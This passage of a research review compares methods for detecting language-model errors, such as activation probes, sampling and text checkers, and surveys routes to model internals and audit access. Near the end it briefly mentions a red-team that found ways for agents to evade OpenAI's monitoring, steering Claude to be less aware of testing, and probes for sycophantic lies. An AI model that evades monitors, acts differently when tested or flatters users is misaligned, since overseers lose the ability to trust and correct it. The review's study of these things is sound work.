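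A fair comparison uses the same answers and, where possible, the same model for both scores. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) made such a comparison in *Grounding Probes*, using answers written from retrieved passages. Their test set, RAGTruth, contains answers from six models, including GPT-4, and human annotators marked every stretch of text the passages didn't support.

The researchers gave an open-weight model with 3 to 14 billion parameters the passages, the question and the finished answer. They then scored the answer in two ways. One score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether any part of the answer lacked support. For the other, they averaged a middle layer's activations over the answer's tokens and applied a linear probe to the average. They also ran two detectors that need only text.

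| Method | Trained on RAGTruth labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the reading model | No | 0.418 to 0.728 |
| MiniCheck, a ready-made text checker | No | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect (large), a text classifier | Yes | 0.864 |
| Probe on the reading model | Yes | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| Probe and LettuceDetect combined | Yes | up to 0.924 |

For every reading model, the probe beat the direct question by at least 0.166. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the direct question used none. LettuceDetect was trained on the same labels and came within 0.03 of the best probe, so most of the probe's lead over the direct question probably comes from the labels. At the default cut-off of 0.5, LettuceDetect was better than the probe at deciding which answers to flag. Combining LettuceDetect with the probe worked best, which suggests that they miss partly different errors.

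The probe took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, depending on the size of the reading model. Lin and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about one run of the model, the same as asking for a confidence score, while sampling takes one run per sample.

Semantic entropy probes are meant to provide the benefit of sampling without having to sample several answers to each new question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled the question high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single activation. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the probe can run on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

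Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of semantic entropy also fell, although its training data had no such passages. The probes save money, but they were worse at finding wrong answers than semantic entropy computed from ten real samples. Because they predict a measure of agreement between samples, they should also miss the errors that this measure misses.

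Some studies report a much larger advantage for probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval with three models, while self-consistency did no better than chance. HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one that ChatGPT wrote. If the study scored those ready-made answers, self-consistency could not tell them apart, because resampling the question gives both the same score. A probe could still succeed by recognising ChatGPT's style. The entropy of attention in the first block alone scored 0.866 to 0.941. A model has done very little factual recall by then, which suggests that this score reflects surface differences between the answers.

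### Performance on new domains

A probe that relies on such surface differences will fail on questions where they don't occur. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these differences. They had three small models write answers to TriviaQA questions and placed the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to tell whether that word matched the answer's correctness. For the capital of Washington State, "Olympia" followed by "True" and "Seattle" followed by "False" are both matches, and the other two combinations are mismatches. Right and wrong answers appear equally often in each group, so an answer's length or style can't reveal which group it belongs to.

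The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of ordinary probes, which are trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA.

| Model | Test questions | Ordinary probe | Probe with "True" or "False" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
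| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The new labels helped in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions, but the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Even the better probes scored only 0.57 to 0.75 on new questions, after training on more than 600,000 examples per model. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, asking five times for a probability distribution and averaging the answers scored about 0.82 on open questions without any training. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it gives no reason to expect a probe trained elsewhere to do better.

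The PopQA results may also understate what the probes can do. Some of the dataset's names are ambiguous, and the models often asked which person the user meant. The automatic marking counted those replies as wrong.

Other probes transfer better. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness did about equally well on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, semantic entropy probes led by 0.08 to 0.11 in AUROC for short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for longer ones. *TriLens* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how uncertain the next-token prediction is at each layer. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.678 for SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the activations themselves. Perhaps the meaning of an uncertain prediction varies less between datasets than the meaning of a direction in activation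 space.

Even in a large model, probes can fail on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and all of them scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they had trained on. But probes trained on general truths failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored about 0.28 on general truths, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Developers building a probe should therefore collect labels from every kind of request the system will receive.

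Results on code are similar. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on programming puzzles but did worse on tasks from real software projects. The probes could also indicate where a fault was likely to be, which a single score for the whole program can't do. Given a program known to be wrong, the best setup ranked a faulty line among its top three candidates 81% of the time.

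Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's next action is correct. A good probe would be valuable because the text-only alternative is weak for agents. When Lin and colleagues had a Qwen2.5 32B agent estimate its chance of success at every step of 300 research questions, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.591, barely above the 0.562 of a baseline that used only the step number. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 72% of the same questions but was overconfident at every step.

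### Errors that a model repeats

Reading a model's activations could help most with errors the model repeats in every sample. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model can encode the right answer internally and still consistently write a wrong one. If this were common, a probe could catch errors that text-only scores would miss. But Tan and colleagues found that detectors that read hidden states also did worse on these self-consistent errors.

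In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divided errors by whether they persist when the question is reworded. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They counted the original error as recoverable if any variant produced the right answer, and as a confabulation if every variant produced a confident wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an answer that changes arbitrarily, so "persistent error" is clearer here.

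Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read internal signals were the best at detecting persistent errors, and they detected these more often than recoverable errors. Methods based on the model's stated uncertainty did worst, since a persistent error contains no hint of doubt. These results support using internal access, but only a few methods represent each approach, and some count towards two. Sampling would also catch persistent errors in which the wrong answer varies, such as when a model names a different wrong city in every sample.

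An instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" also removed most of these errors. When Kim and colleagues added a variant with this instruction, persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, because the model admitted doubt in at least one variant. The uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why some errors are hard to detect even with access to a model's activations. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can correctly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there. Both answers come from the same learned association, so their activations are similar. To identify such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the model's prediction shifted.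 If it shifted more than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association.

They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Errors from associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
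| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Probes still gave a weak signal for association errors, while token probability and popularity gave none. Scores based on agreement between samples also performed poorly. Association errors made up 16% of all errors but 29% of those about the most popular subjects, which users are probably more likely to ask about.

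A probe can detect some confident errors that text-only scores miss, but an AUROC of 0.69 is too low to rely on. Looking up Obama's birthplace would show whether the answer is right, and it needs only text access. Activations are most useful to someone who already runs the model, has labelled answers from the intended use, and handles too many questions to sample several answers or run a search for each one.

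### Ways to get access

| Route | What it permits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | Reading and changing any activation for every answer | The best closed models are stronger, and the user needs hardware |
| Have an open-weight model read a closed model's answers | A probe score for each of the closed model's answers | The probe never sees the activations that produced the answer |
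| Use a hosted research service | Reading and changing activations of large open-weight models | Only the models it hosts, and no closed ones |
| Rely on the provider's own tests | Evidence about the closed model itself | The provider chooses what to test and publish |
| Obtain audit access | Independent tests of a closed model, in principle with its internals | Few outsiders get it, and its depth varies |

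### Open-weight models and stand-ins

Many companies serve open-weight models with vLLM, a program built for speed that normally hides activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a free plug-in that makes them available. The user writes a configuration file that names the model and the layers to read or change. One component saves activations for a probe, and another adds a steering vector whose strength the user can set for each request.

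The plug-in's working examples include one that estimates the risk of a hallucination before the model generates its first token, and another that checks whether an agent's next action is likely to follow a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that a tool returned. Ko and colleagues report that reading and steering slow generation only slightly, but warn that doing so at too many layers can slow it a lot.

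The developer has to train the probe or find the vector before using the plug-in, and repeat this for each model. Probes can also become less accurate when run at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this accidentally, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by some months, so using one usually means giving up some ability. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A closed model that makes far fewer mistakes may be the better choice even if its confidence scores are worse, so a developer should compare whole systems.

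Some researchers instead study an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one. A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on the other, because their activations use different coordinates. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on three models with about 8 billion parameters and activation vectors of the same length. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained on but performed almost at chance when applied directly to another.

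A general finding, such as "middle layers show whether an answer is true", is more likely to hold on the closed model, but outsiders can't check whether it does. It may not, as DoLa's early gains failed to appear in most other models.

Having the open-weight model read the closed model's answers avoids this problem, because the probe runs on the same reading model whichever model wrote the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that their probe's AUROC drops by about 0.02 on answers from a model not in its training data. The probe needs the source passages, and it detects claims that those passages don't support rather than claims that are false.

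The default cut-off also works poorly for strong models. On the two models that added unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 score was about 0.40, compared with as much as 0.76 overall. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad answers flagged. A user of a current closed model, which probably makes fewer such errors, would need to set a new cut-off using labelled answers.

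### Hosted research services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers test a probe or steering vector on a model too large for their own machines. A researcher writes the experiment with a library called nnsight, which sends it to NDIF's servers. The servers run the model, apply the requested changes and return the saved activations.

The service works only with the models it hosts, and users have to send private prompts outside their own systems. It is meant for research, so it suits a trial better than a product that answers customers all day. Before renting servers, a company could use it to test whether a probe beats text-only scores on the company's own questions.

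### The provider's own tests

Only the provider can routinely test a closed model's activations. Such tests can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss, as when Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 to be less aware of being tested.

Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) by Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

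Customers can't see what these monitors compute, so they can't use it as a confidence score. Providers also design their tests to answer their own questions, not the customer's. For example, a steering experiment on test awareness provides little evidence about whether the model gets drug doses right, so a customer who needs to know that still has to grade the model's answers.

### Audit access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than a model's text output. With text alone, they can find failures only by trying inputs, and may miss a rare failure or misread its cause. Gradients let them search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. Changing activations or fine-tuning the model can reveal abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary use. The paper also recommends giving auditors documents, training details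 and the developer's own test results, which help them decide where to look.

Developers can object that access could help someone steal the weights and that auditors would learn trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could send their tests to the developer's servers or work on its premises, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, since researchers have recovered a hidden output matrix from ordinary API responses. Limiting how much data leaves the developer's servers would reduce the risk further. The secrecy problem is harder, because if auditors can't publish the important evidence, readers have to take their conclusions on trust.

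In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, though "other technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't give customers or independent researchers a right to inspect a model.

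Recent outside reviews have depended on agreements with the developer, and they have been thorough without necessarily involving activations. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), from the evaluator METR, describes one such review. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

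METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how secrecy limits what an independent assessment can disclose. Anthropic gave METR internal data on how fast its models were improving, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
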